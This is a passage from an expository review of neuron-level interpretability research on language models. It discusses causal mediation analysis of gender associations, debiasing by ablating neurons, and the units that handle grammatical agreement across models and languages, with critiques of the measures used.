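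*Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020) found that recurrent networks also learned number agreement when trained on sentences with unnatural structures. The weights that handled natural and unnatural structures overlapped heavily, and Mitchell and Bowers found no single concept of number agreement that covered all the inputs. The ablation results still hold for what one trained network does with English, but these findings make it harder to argue that the network learned agreement because it has anything like a human disposition towards grammar. Kuncoro and colleagues found that agreement improved when syntax determined the model's architecture, but not when the model only received syntactic information as extra input.

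People find sentences with three levels of nesting almost impossible to follow, and such sentences hardly ever occur. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the LSTM and people might differ only in degree, with the LSTM able to carry one long-range number at a time and people able to carry two. Their experiment could not settle this, because it didn't test people on sentences that required carrying three.

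## Which neurons carry gendered associations?

A language model that strongly prefers "she" after "The nurse said that" has picked up an association from its training text, since English grammar doesn't determine which pronoun comes next. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the units that pass this association from the profession to the pronoun. They worked mainly with GPT-2, a family of transformers from OpenAI. They set a unit to the value it would have had if the sentence had been about a man, and measured how much the prediction changed.

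### Total, direct and indirect effects

The method comes from research on cause and effect in fields such as medicine. Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. In a network, a change of input word corresponds to the drug, a unit to the aspirin, and the prediction to the disease. Researchers can run the same sentence both with and without the change, which is an advantage over studying patients.

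Vig and colleagues measured a model's preference in a sentence *u* as a ratio of two probabilities:

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical pronoun} \mid u)}{p(\text{stereotypical pronoun} \mid u)}$$

After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. They then changed "nurse" to "man". After "The man said that", "he" had 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio:

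$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

For a profession stereotyped as male, such as "doctor", they put in "woman" and turned the ratio the other way up.

To separate the two routes, they changed either the word or the unit, but not both. Let *z* be the unit's value, and let the subscripts show which word each part comes from:

$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{man},\,z(\text{nurse})}(u)}{y_{\text{nurse}}(u)} - 1\right] \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,z(\text{man})}(u)}{y_{\text{nurse}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

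𝔼 is the average over all sentences. In the natural direct effect (NDE), the sentence contains "man" but the unit keeps its value for "nurse". In the natural indirect effect (NIE), the sentence contains "nurse" and only the unit takes its value for "man".

As an example with invented numbers, suppose changing one unit moves "he" to 4% and "she" to 20%. The ratio becomes 0.2, so the indirect effect is 0.2/0.14 − 1, or 0.43. Suppose also that the ratio is 13 when the sentence has "man" and the unit keeps its old value. The direct effect is then 13/0.14 − 1, or 91.9. The two effects sum to 92.3, close to the total effect of 92.6. In a linear system, they would sum to the total exactly. This isn't guaranteed in a transformer, but Vig and colleagues found that it roughly held for attention heads.

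### Four per cent of the hidden dimensions

Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates, such as "The ___ said that" and "The ___ was promoted because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 test sentences. They ran these through five versions of GPT-2, with 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and through a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in the random copy, so the association comes from training. The effect was 225 in the largest version but only 97 in the second largest, so it did not rise steadily with size.

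A "neuron" here is a hidden dimension at the position of the profession word, either in the embedding (the vector that first represents the word) or in a later layer. Vig and colleagues ranked these neurons by their individual indirect effects, then changed the top ones together in growing groups. In GPT-2 small, changing the top 4% (about 400 of nearly 10,000) had as large an effect as changing all of them. Of these 400, 57% were in the embedding and the first layer, which together hold about 15% of the neurons. Most neurons outside the top 4% added little, and many reduced the effect.

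Attention heads showed a different pattern. On sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of changing them all, and the heads with the largest effects were in the middle layers. This makes sense if the early layers represent the profession and the heads then carry information about it to other words.

In the five other transformers, the effect was less concentrated in the earliest layers than in GPT-2. In most of them it declined more gradually with depth, but in Transformer-XL it rose through the first third of the layers. Vig and colleagues had no convincing explanation for the difference.

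The researchers also tested the singular "they", replacing the profession with "person". In GPT-2 medium, the effect was smaller and spread much more evenly over the layers, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had no distinct, compact representation of gender-neutral reference. But the measurement may partly explain this result. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", "they" may well refer to people other than the accountant, and the probability of "they" combines both readings.

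### How much of "nurse" became "man"?

The concentration in early layers is limited evidence about where the model stores gendered associations, because the embedding identifies the input word. Replacing every coordinate of the embedding for "nurse" with the one for "man" in effect changes the input to "man", so the full effect must follow. Replacing a few hundred of the most influential coordinates, most of them in the first two sets of units, replaces part of the word. The experiment shows that replacing this small part is enough to change the pronoun, but not that those coordinates hold a stereotype about nurses.

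Using "man" for comparison also makes the measure mix a stereotype about nurses with the knowledge that a man is usually "he". A model with no stereotype would give "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", a ratio of 1. If its ratio for "man" were still 13.1, the total effect would be 12.1. The effect would be zero only if the model treated "nurse" just like "man". A unit with a large indirect effect may therefore carry only the knowledge about "man".

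These units are also coordinates of the hidden state, and nothing in the architecture makes those axes special. Vig and colleagues did not repeat the ranking after rotating the axes, so we can't tell whether 4% is unusually low or about what a random set of axes would give.

### Ratios of small probabilities

A ratio becomes very sensitive when the probability it starts from is small. If the model had given "he" 1% after "nurse" instead of 3.1%, with everything else the same, the total effect would have been about 293 instead of 92.6. The share that "he" has of the two pronouns' combined probability is much less sensitive. The swap to "man" raises that share by 81 percentage points in the original example and would raise it by 89 in the altered one.

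A few sentences with tiny starting probabilities can therefore dominate an average. The breakdown by profession suggests something like this happened. For GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues report an average effect of 129 for stereotypically female professions, 15 for male ones and 112 overall. But their list has 130 male professions and only 29 female ones, so the overall figure should be about 36. The other sizes of GPT-2 have the same mismatch, so the "male" and "female" labels are probably swapped. If so, the very large effects come from male professions, after which "she" is presumably rare.

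The ratio also affects one of the paper's main conclusions. When Vig and colleagues changed the units of GPT-2 small one at a time, the separate effects added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when they changed all the units at once. They concluded that the units work together and amplify one another. However, proportional changes compound, as interest does, even when the units are independent. Many small increases that add up to 4.0 can multiply the ratio by up to $e^{4.0}$, an effect of about 54. Compounding could therefore account for much of the gap in GPT-2 small and all of it in the smallest model. In the largest model, the separate effects add up to 2.9, which would compound to about 17, compared with the measured 225. These figures are rough because they rely on averages over sentences whose effects vary widely.

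Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with three other measures, including one based on differences between probabilities. They found the same overall patterns, but the effects were less concentrated in a few components. The 4% figure is best read as specific to one model and one measure.

### When is a preferred pronoun a harm?

Vig and colleagues count a ratio of 1 as perfectly unbiased, which is debatable as a standard for prediction. If most texts about nurses use "she", a model that gives both pronouns equal probability predicts those texts less well. The size of the effect correlated only moderately (0.35 to 0.45) with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is.

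In *Gender Bias in Transformer Models*, Nemani, Joel and colleagues (2023) class gender bias as a representational harm, which concerns how a group is portrayed, rather than an allocative harm, which concerns who gets a job or a loan. They distinguish denigration, stereotyping and under-representation, and find no consensus on how to measure gender bias. If a model assigns a higher probability to "He is a doctor" than to "She is a doctor", they count this as both stereotyping and under-representation.

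The associations behind a pronoun preference can cause allocative harm when someone bases decisions on them. Nemani and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The tool marked down résumés that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports teams, and Amazon abandoned it. A unit's indirect effect on "he" and "she" doesn't show how such a system would rank an applicant, so anyone who edits units to reduce bias has to test the behaviour they care about directly.

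### Switching off about one neuron

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, tried to remove bias by setting MLP neurons to zero. They used BERT and RoBERTa, transformers that fill in blanks, and gave them sentences such as "The gender of this lonely person is ___". They wanted the neurons responsible for the gap between the probabilities of two answers, such as "female" and "male". For a neuron *w* with a normal activation of $\bar w$, the score is

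$$\mathrm{IG}^2(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,\big|P(d_1 \mid \alpha \bar w) - P(d_2 \mid \alpha \bar w)\big|}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two answers. The integral raises the neuron from zero to its normal activation and adds up the changes in the gap along the way. (In practice, they used 20 steps.) If the gap is 0.23 with the neuron at zero and 0.30 at its normal activation, the score is 0.07. A high score therefore means that switching off this neuron alone would narrow the gap.

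The researchers switched off every neuron that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. In BERT, this meant an average of 1.09 neurons for gender and 14.57 for ethnicity. In one test, on a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had retrained to be less biased, switching off the neurons narrowed the gap between "female" and "male" by 23%, and doubling their activations widened it by 29%. Changing random neurons had very little effect. Some of the narrowing is to be expected, since the score measures how much the gap shrinks when a neuron's activation is set to zero.

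StereoSet is a better test because Liu and colleagues had not used its sentences to find the neurons. It gives each sentence in a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a nonsensical version, for example that girls tend to be more "soft", "determined" or "fish" than boys. The stereotype score is how often a model gives the stereotypical version a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one, and the ideal is 50%. The language score is how often it gives a meaningful version a higher probability than the nonsensical one.

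Switching off the neurons that contributed to the gap between two answers lowered BERT's stereotype score from 56.93 to 52.78 and its language score only from 87.29 to 86.64. RoBERTa's stereotype score fell from 62.46 to 57.43, also with little loss in its language score. When Liu and colleagues instead switched off all the neurons that contributed to either answer, BERT's language score fell to 31.47.

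The neurons were very specific to the pair of groups and the type of adjective. Most stayed the same when only the wording of the sentence changed, but a different pair or type of adjective gave an almost entirely different set. For ethnicity in BERT, an average of 10.97 neurons were shared across wordings, compared with 0.34 across different pairs or adjective types. This is evidence against a general bias neuron, and it means that removing one association may leave related ones in place.

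### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used a task in which the right and wrong answers were easier to tell apart. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small transformer, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every answer right from gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

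The researchers then removed 55 units, either neurons or sparse autoencoder features, from the transformer to make the classifier ignore gender. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the test data. Accuracy for gender should fall to 50. The last column gives accuracy for the worst-performing of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
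| 55 neurons removed, chosen with test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with test labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 features removed, chosen by people | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier relied mostly on gender. Marks and colleagues used the gender labels of the balanced data to find the most influential neurons, then removed them. This helped, but gender still predicted the classifier's answers 73.2% of the time. Removing features worked far better and didn't require those labels. The researchers inspected 67 features that mattered to the classifier and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to a person's profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. They gave up on doing the same with neurons because they could interpret almost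 none of them.

The comparison is weaker evidence against MLP neurons than it looks. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it, so there is little reason to expect many of their neurons to be meaningful. Removing 55 of each is also an arbitrary way to equalize the comparison. If gender is spread over several hundred coordinates, 55 are too few, and removing more might have worked better or might have ruined the classifier. Either way, the result is evidence against the idea that a few coordinates hold most of a model's information about gender.

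### Stereotypes and facts in the same neurons

A model that no longer associates nurses with "she" should still associate women with "she". In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) test stereotypes separately from word meaning, using prompts such as "The nurse is nice, isn't ___" for stereotypes and "The woman is nice, isn't ___" for meaning. They identified the MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B that contributed most to stereotyped gender predictions, then set the top 10 or 50 to zero.

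Turning off 50 neurons in Llama reduced the stereotypical answer's share of the probability from 67.7% to 47.0% and raised the neutral answer's share from 3.4% to 29.2%. The shares compare three answers: the expected gender, the opposite one and a neutral word such as "they". Turning off the neurons also reduced the correct answer's share on the factual sentences, from 91.5% to 79.9%, and raised the wrong gender's share from 7.2% to 12.4%. The intact model preferred the correct gender in every factual sentence, but with the neurons off it preferred the wrong gender in 5.5% of them and the neutral word in another 5.0%.

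The stereotypes weakened more than the facts, so the neurons were somewhat selective. Veloso and Schütze got a less encouraging result on a second set of sentences when they switched off 10 neurons in Llama. The gap between masculine and feminine answers shrank by about 5 points in sentences with a clue to the person's gender, where a gap is correct. In sentences without a clue, it shrank by 0.6 points, which could be chance.

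They also tried removing only the neurons that appeared for stereotyped predictions of gender and not for factual ones. This had too little effect to change the model's final answers. Perhaps "nurse" and "woman" both lead the model to represent the person as female, and the same later steps then turn this into "she". Few neurons would then serve only the stereotype.

Some of the damage went beyond gender. In places where a pronoun was expected, removing five neurons from Olmo reduced the number of personal pronouns among its most likely next tokens from 308 to 130 and increased the number of base-form verbs from 232 to 344. Some of this confusion would look like progress on a benchmark that measures only whether stereotyped answers become less likely. On StereoSet, which Liu and colleagues had used, removing the neurons from Llama changed the probabilities in the desired direction, but the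 changes were too small to be statistically significant.

### Which way does a neuron push?

In many current models, an MLP neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative as well as positive. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) describes a neuron in layer 14 of Llama-7B whose output weights favour words like "himself" and disfavour words like "herself". Its activation is 0.18 after "The guard is a" and −0.06 after "The nurse is a". The negative sign reverses the effect of the weights, so the neuron nudges the model towards "man" in the first sentence and towards "woman" in the second. Setting the neuron to zero weakens both effects.

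Yu and Ananiadou also found neurons that were important to these predictions but unrelated to gender. These neurons were in very early layers, activated strongly on the marker that opens a text, and seemed to support common words in general. Switching off two of them cut the model's accuracy in reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5%, and in arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. For 3 + 5, the model's output became 1. Ranking neurons by their importance to a gendered prediction can therefore select neurons that almost every prediction depends on. To avoid this, Yu and Ananiadou combined two ways of choosing neurons, and they report less gender bias in five models with their other abilities intact.

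Switching off neurons can also preserve a model's general abilities but change its bias unpredictably. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) compared neurons' activations on pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "A man approached the officer on the street" and the same sentence with "woman". They scored each neuron by the size of the difference, averaged over the pairs, and set the highest-scoring ones to zero. With up to 40 neurons switched off, a Llama model with one billion parameters kept 99.49% of its performance in reasoning and general knowledge, but its bias sometimes fell and sometimes rose.

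This is because the score ignores the direction of the difference. A neuron that averages 0.8 for "man" and 0.3 for "woman" gets the same score as one that averages 0.3 and 0.8, though the first may strengthen a stereotype and the second may counteract it, so removing both has no predictable result. The score that Liu and colleagues used avoids this problem because it is positive only if a neuron widens the gap between two answers. Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability depend on largely separate circuits. Their evidence supports this for reasoning benchmarks, but such benchmarks could easily miss the kind of loss in factual gender that Veloso and Schütze found.

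Other researchers have stopped trying to delete biased neurons, which *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) describes as specific to one group and often involved in other functions. That paper instead strengthens neurons that seem to encode knowledge about bias, and reports the best or second-best reduction of bias in three models, with reasoning preserved. *I CAN Debias* (2026) reports units in the attention blocks of deeper layers that seem to suppress bias. The units found with gender examples also had the strongest effect on other kinds of bias. If that result holds, the units that counteract bias are more general than the ones Liu and colleagues switched off, which hardly overlapped from one case to the next.

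### Near the input or near the output?

Vig and colleagues found their strongest gender neurons in the embedding and first layer, while Liu and colleagues found most of theirs in the last three of BERT's and RoBERTa's 12 layers. The two studies examined different stages of the same process. Vig and colleagues changed the representation of the profession the model had just read, and Liu and colleagues studied the blank the model was about to fill.

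In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) looked for MLP neurons that were more active on feminine, masculine or gender-neutral sentences. On the larger of their two datasets, most of the neurons they found were in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Every sentence in that dataset contained a gendered or neutral term and at least one matching pronoun, so many of the neurons may only respond to words like "she" or "actress", much as the token detectors in OPT's early layers respond to "weather".

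You and colleagues tested the neurons by asking the models to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form with the neurons for the other two forms switched off. The wording changed little. In Llama's feminine rewrites, feminine terms rose by 0.89 percentage points as a share of all words, and masculine terms fell by 0.33. Two annotators judged that about 97% of the rewrites matched the requested gender, up from 86% without the intervention. They judged that 93% kept the original meaning, down from 96%, but disagreed about whether the intervention had harmed the meaning at all.

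Neutral rewrites were the hardest. The share of neutral terms rose in only one of the four pairings of two models with two datasets. Six years earlier, Vig and colleagues had also failed to find a small set of units for the singular "they" in GPT-2.

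## Do transformers also have neurons for grammatical agreement?

Some neurons in transformers affect agreement, but each one found so far matters much less than units 776 and 988 did in the LSTM. It is also less clear whether these neurons track a grammatical relation or just make certain word forms more likely.

### Swapping the subject's number

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues applied the method that Vig and colleagues had used for gender to subject-verb agreement. They studied five sizes of GPT-2 and two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet, with 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In two structures the verb directly follows its subject, as in "the athlete confuses" or, inside a relative clause, "the friend that the lawyers like". In the other four, the subject and verb are separated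 by one adverb, two adverbs, a prepositional phrase ("the mother behind the cars approves") or a relative clause ("the farmer that the parents love confuses").

For each prompt, they divided the probability of the wrong verb form by that of the right one to get a ratio *y*. They then switched the subject between singular and plural, which makes the wrong form right. The total effect of the switch is

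$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{1}{y_{\text{sg}}\; y_{\text{pl}}} - 1$$

If the right form is 50 times as likely as the wrong one after each subject, each *y* is 0.02 and the total effect is 2,499.

In GPT-2, the average total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed the subject, compared with less than 250 for gender. An adverb between the subject and verb raised the effect, perhaps because adverbs signal that a verb is coming, while a noun there lowered it. Larger models did not have consistently larger effects. GPT-2 also preferred the correct verb form more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones, whatever the sentence structure. It may therefore treat the plural as the default, whereas LSTMs seemed to default to the singular.

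Finlayson and colleagues then measured the indirect effect of one neuron at a time, counting each hidden dimension as a neuron, as Vig and colleagues had.

### One mechanism or two?

In each layer, Finlayson and colleagues looked at the 5% of neurons with the largest indirect effects. When the verb directly followed the subject, the effects in GPT-2 grew towards the last layer. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the bottom of the network and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues took this as a sign of two mechanisms, one for adjacent subjects and verbs and one for separated ones, much like the LSTM's short-range and long-range units.

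Part of this has a simpler explanation, in which a single mechanism could produce both patterns. Vig and colleagues had changed neurons at the profession word's position, and the equivalent here is the subject's position. When the verb comes right after the subject, GPT-2 predicts it from the subject's own hidden state, so a change in the top layer affects the prediction directly. When another word comes between them, GPT-2 predicts the verb from that word's hidden state. Attention can bring in information from the subject's lower layers, but a change in the subject's top layer comes too late to affect the prediction.

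XLNet fits this explanation. It predicts each word from a separate position even when the verb comes next, and it showed only the second pattern. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the difference to XLNet's training on many word orders.

But position can't explain everything. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) also found two patterns in BERT-type models, which always predict the verb at its own position. They left open whether the patterns come from two mechanisms or from one whose output the model uses in different ways.

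### How many neurons does it take?

Mueller and colleagues also changed neurons in growing groups, starting with those that had the largest individual effects. For English sentences with the verb right after the subject, they had to change 17.5% of GPT-2 Medium's 25,600 neurons (about 4,500) to match the effect of changing the subject itself. The figure was 4.5% for XGLM, a multilingual model that also reads from left to right. It was about 1% for BERT, the smallest group they tried, but the total effect in BERT-type models was often far smaller, so the percentages aren't comparable.

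The effect often kept rising past this point, then fell as they added the remaining neurons. In multilingual BERT, it peaked at about 340 neurons and ended near zero. Many neurons in that model weakly favour the wrong verb, and together they cancel out the ones that favour the right verb. Mueller and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's answers can underestimate how much its neurons respond to syntax.

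In the LSTM, two cells tracked grammatical number over long distances, while many units tracked it over short ones. XGLM showed the opposite pattern. When a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, nearly every group of neurons that Mueller and colleagues added increased the effect, whereas agreement between adjacent words depended on a smaller share of the neurons. As with quotation marks, a transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier words, so it has less need for a dedicated storage unit.

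The comparison is somewhat unfair to transformers, though. The LSTM researchers removed units, while Mueller and colleagues swapped neurons' values. Also, the axes of the hidden state are largely arbitrary, so a single direction that carries grammatical number can appear as small changes in thousands of coordinates. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* traces most of the effect of Pythia-1b's main attention head for agreement to a single direction in the head's output.

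### The same neurons in different sentences

If a model has a general mechanism for agreement, the same neurons should matter in different sentence structures. Finlayson and colleagues scored how similar each pair of structures was, using features such as the distance between subject and verb, and compared these scores with how many top neurons the pair shared. Similarity and overlap matched fairly well in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers. This is modest evidence that similar structures share more neurons, because the researchers report the best-matching layer for each model and had increased the weight of distance after their first scores rated some structures as more alike than they thought right.

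Mueller and colleagues compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each agreement structure with the top 30 for common word pairs, such as "coaxial cable", and for plausible descriptions, such as "red apple". Different agreement structures shared many neurons, but almost none with the word pairs or descriptions. So these neurons do more than predict familiar sequences. However, neither comparison involved a choice between two forms of a verb, so the neurons might respond to verb endings rather than to agreement itself.

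### A neuron for "these" and "those"

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, searched for MLP neurons that handle agreement in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2. They used a method that Dai and colleagues (2022) had used to find "knowledge neurons", small groups of MLP neurons that were supposed to store facts such as the capital of Canada. It scores neurons as Liu and colleagues did for gender, but uses the probability of the right word instead of the gap between two answers. A neuron's score is roughly how much that probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. Niu and colleagues kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one in a large share of the prompts, and adjusted that share until two to five neurons were left.

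The sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs, which are nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. In one set, BERT had to choose the determiner in sentences like "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. A neuron in layer 9 passed the test for every noun that Niu and colleagues paired with "these" or "those", but for none of the singular nouns. A neuron in layer 10 passed for most nouns paired with "this" or "that", but for none of the plural ones. A third neuron passed for about 90% of the singular pairs, but Niu and colleagues excluded it because it also scored highly for a few plural pairs and separated singular from plural poorly.

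Setting the plural neuron to zero made "these" and "those" less likely, which the method used to choose it more or less guarantees. It also made "two", "both", "several" and "various" less likely, though these words had played no part in the search, and made most singular words more likely. Setting the singular neuron to zero had a similar but weaker effect in the other direction.

BERT still nearly always chose the right determiner. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on these sentences, and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three variants. By contrast, removing unit 776 alone from the LSTM had reduced accuracy on some sentences to about chance. Results for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 were similar to those for BERT. Setting GPT-2's singular neurons to zero lowered the probability of singular verbs and hardly affected plural ones. The effects were weaker in Llama 2, which Niu and colleagues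 attributed to each neuron mattering less in a larger model.

Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons store patterns of which words tend to occur together, rather than a grammatical rule. They give two reasons. First, removing the neurons seldom changes the model's choice, so the decision must depend on the rest of the network. Second, the plural neuron also affected "scattered", a word that often occurs with plural nouns but doesn't require one, as "scattered rioting" shows.

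The first reason is good evidence that the rule isn't stored in a single place, but the rule might still exist in several copies. The second reason is less convincing, because if a neuron signals that the noun is plural, a well-trained model should use that signal to raise the probability of every word that usually goes with plural nouns, including "scattered".

### Do different kinds of agreement share units?

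In English, verbs agree with their subjects, determiners agree with nouns ("those horses"), and reflexive pronouns agree with the nouns they refer to ("many teenagers were helping themselves"). *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) examined whether large models use the same units for all three kinds of agreement. It tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on all 67 sets of sentences in BLiMP, each covering one grammatical phenomenon.

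They borrowed their method from brain imaging, where researchers find the regions that respond to faces by comparing responses to faces with responses to other objects. For each set, they recorded the absolute value of every hidden dimension at the last token of each sentence. They then used a *t*-test to compare grammatical with ungrammatical sentences and kept the 1% of units with the highest scores, about 870 of 87,040 in Gemma. The selection was reliable, as lists from two halves of the same set overlapped by 63% to 95%, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

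Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units on average, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. No unit was on all 67 lists, so there was no general syntax unit. Most of BLiMP's other categories had much less overlap within them than agreement did.

However, the units might respond to anything unexpected in a sentence. To check this, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no grammatical rule. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. That is just below the range of overlaps between kinds of agreement, so a good part of the overlap between those kinds may come from a general response to odd sentences.

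Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average across the 67 phenomena, compared with 1.68 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues used an average value instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.88 points for the selected units and 5.82 for random ones. This second test is hard to interpret because they gave every unit the same value, averaged over the whole network, which could do damage whichever units received it.

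They also removed each phenomenon's full list of units, never just the shared ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the shared units matter for agreement, as they acknowledge. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, make a similar criticism of this approach. Instead, they swapped the activations of attention heads and MLP blocks between sentences. They looked at constructions in which a word like "who" belongs to a later gap, as in "the man knows who the teacher liked". In Pythia-1B, the same few attention heads mattered in all seven of these constructions. They found no shared mechanism for "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation or a question.

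### Sharing across languages

In Gemma, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that agreement units for English and Russian overlapped by 10% on average, and those for English and Chinese by 2%. Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, so the Chinese tests used pronouns and classifiers (words that link numerals to nouns). For subject-verb agreement alone, the overlap ranged from 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero between Tamil and Breton. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units. But such pairs often have similar words and endings too, so syntax may not be the cause.

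Mueller and colleagues had found less sharing between languages. In XGLM, agreement neurons overlapped across languages more than expected by chance, but much less than across structures within one language. In multilingual BERT, they rarely overlapped across languages.

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads across 29 languages. They gave models conjugation exercises consisting of a verb's infinitive followed by a pronoun. They then copied the output of one head at a time from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another, and measured how far this restored the right verb form. Languages whose verbs change with the subject relied on similar heads. English resembled these languages most in the third person singular, the only place where its regular verbs take an ending.

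### Grammar or word endings?

Some of the neurons that Niu and colleagues list for BERT seem to depend more on whether the model is choosing a noun than on the kind of agreement involved. Their search found three neurons for choosing a noun to match a verb ("the dress crumples"). All three also appear among the neurons for choosing a noun to match a determiner ("that grocery store"), but none appears in the lists for choosing a determiner or a verb.

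One neuron in Llama 2 is on the lists for singular nouns, plural verbs and singular reflexives, which do not share a grammatical number. But in English, "horse", "greet" and "herself" all lack the final *-s* of "horses", "greets" and "themselves". The neuron is also absent from the lists for nouns with irregular plurals, such as "child" and "children", where *-s* does not distinguish singular from plural, so it may favour words without *-s*. This can't be the full explanation, because the neuron is on the list for "himself" but not the one for "herself". Niu and colleagues did not test the neuron separately, and their method favours this kind of neuron because it scores neurons by how much they raise the probability of a particular word.

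The results of Kryvosheieva and colleagues are harder to explain by word endings. A unit that simply favours plural endings should be about as active in ungrammatical sentences as in grammatical ones, if both contain similar numbers of plurals. Two of their test sets covered agreement between determiners and nouns, one by changing the noun and the other by changing the determiner, and these shared 86% of their units. The shared units seem to respond to the mismatch between the two words, whichever word causes it. This would be a response to grammar, but detecting an error in a finished sentence is a different task from choosing the right word.

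The shared attention heads are better evidence of a shared mechanism for choosing the verb form. Verb endings differ between languages, so a head that helps in many languages can't just be promoting one ending. It more likely carries information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports that large models use largely separate components for rules based on sentence structure and rules based on word order.

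The two readings may describe different stages of one process. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* describes ten MLP neurons in Pythia-1b that respond to plural subjects, and eight others that act where the model predicts the verb and affect which form it chooses. Activations taken from one sentence structure could mostly control agreement in another, which supports a shared mechanism, but the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb.

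## Can a probe tell which neurons encode a grammatical property?

The search for agreement neurons mostly dealt with one grammatical relation at a time. From 2018, researchers began to rank all of a network's neurons for tense, case, gender and many other properties at once. Most used probes, which need only a tagged text and a record of the network's activations. A probe can show that a set of neurons contains enough information to predict a property, but it is much harder to show that these are the neurons the network relies on.

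### Ranking neurons by a probe's weights

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, studied LSTMs that translated text or predicted the next word. They ran each network on sentences whose words had tags such as "noun" or "verb", and recorded every entry of the hidden states at each word. A linear probe then learned to predict the tag $l_i$ of word *i* from these activations $x_i$, by minimising

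$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2$$

where θ stands for the probe's weights. The first penalty is the L1 penalty that exposed the sentiment neuron, which can leave out duplicates. The second adds up the squares of the weights, which encourages the probe to share weight between duplicates. If two neurons always have the same value and the probe needs a total weight of 2, putting it all on one neuron costs 2² = 4, while a weight of 1 on each costs 1² + 1² = 2.

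To rank the neurons, Dalvi and colleagues started with those that had the largest weights for each tag, up to a small percentage of that tag's total weight. They then raised the percentage step by step, adding the new neurons to the list each time. The table shows the percentage of English words that a probe tagged correctly using parts of this list for a translation network.

| Neurons kept | Original probe, other neurons set to zero | New probe trained on these neurons |
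|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | – |
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 |
| Top 20% | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5 | 87.2 |

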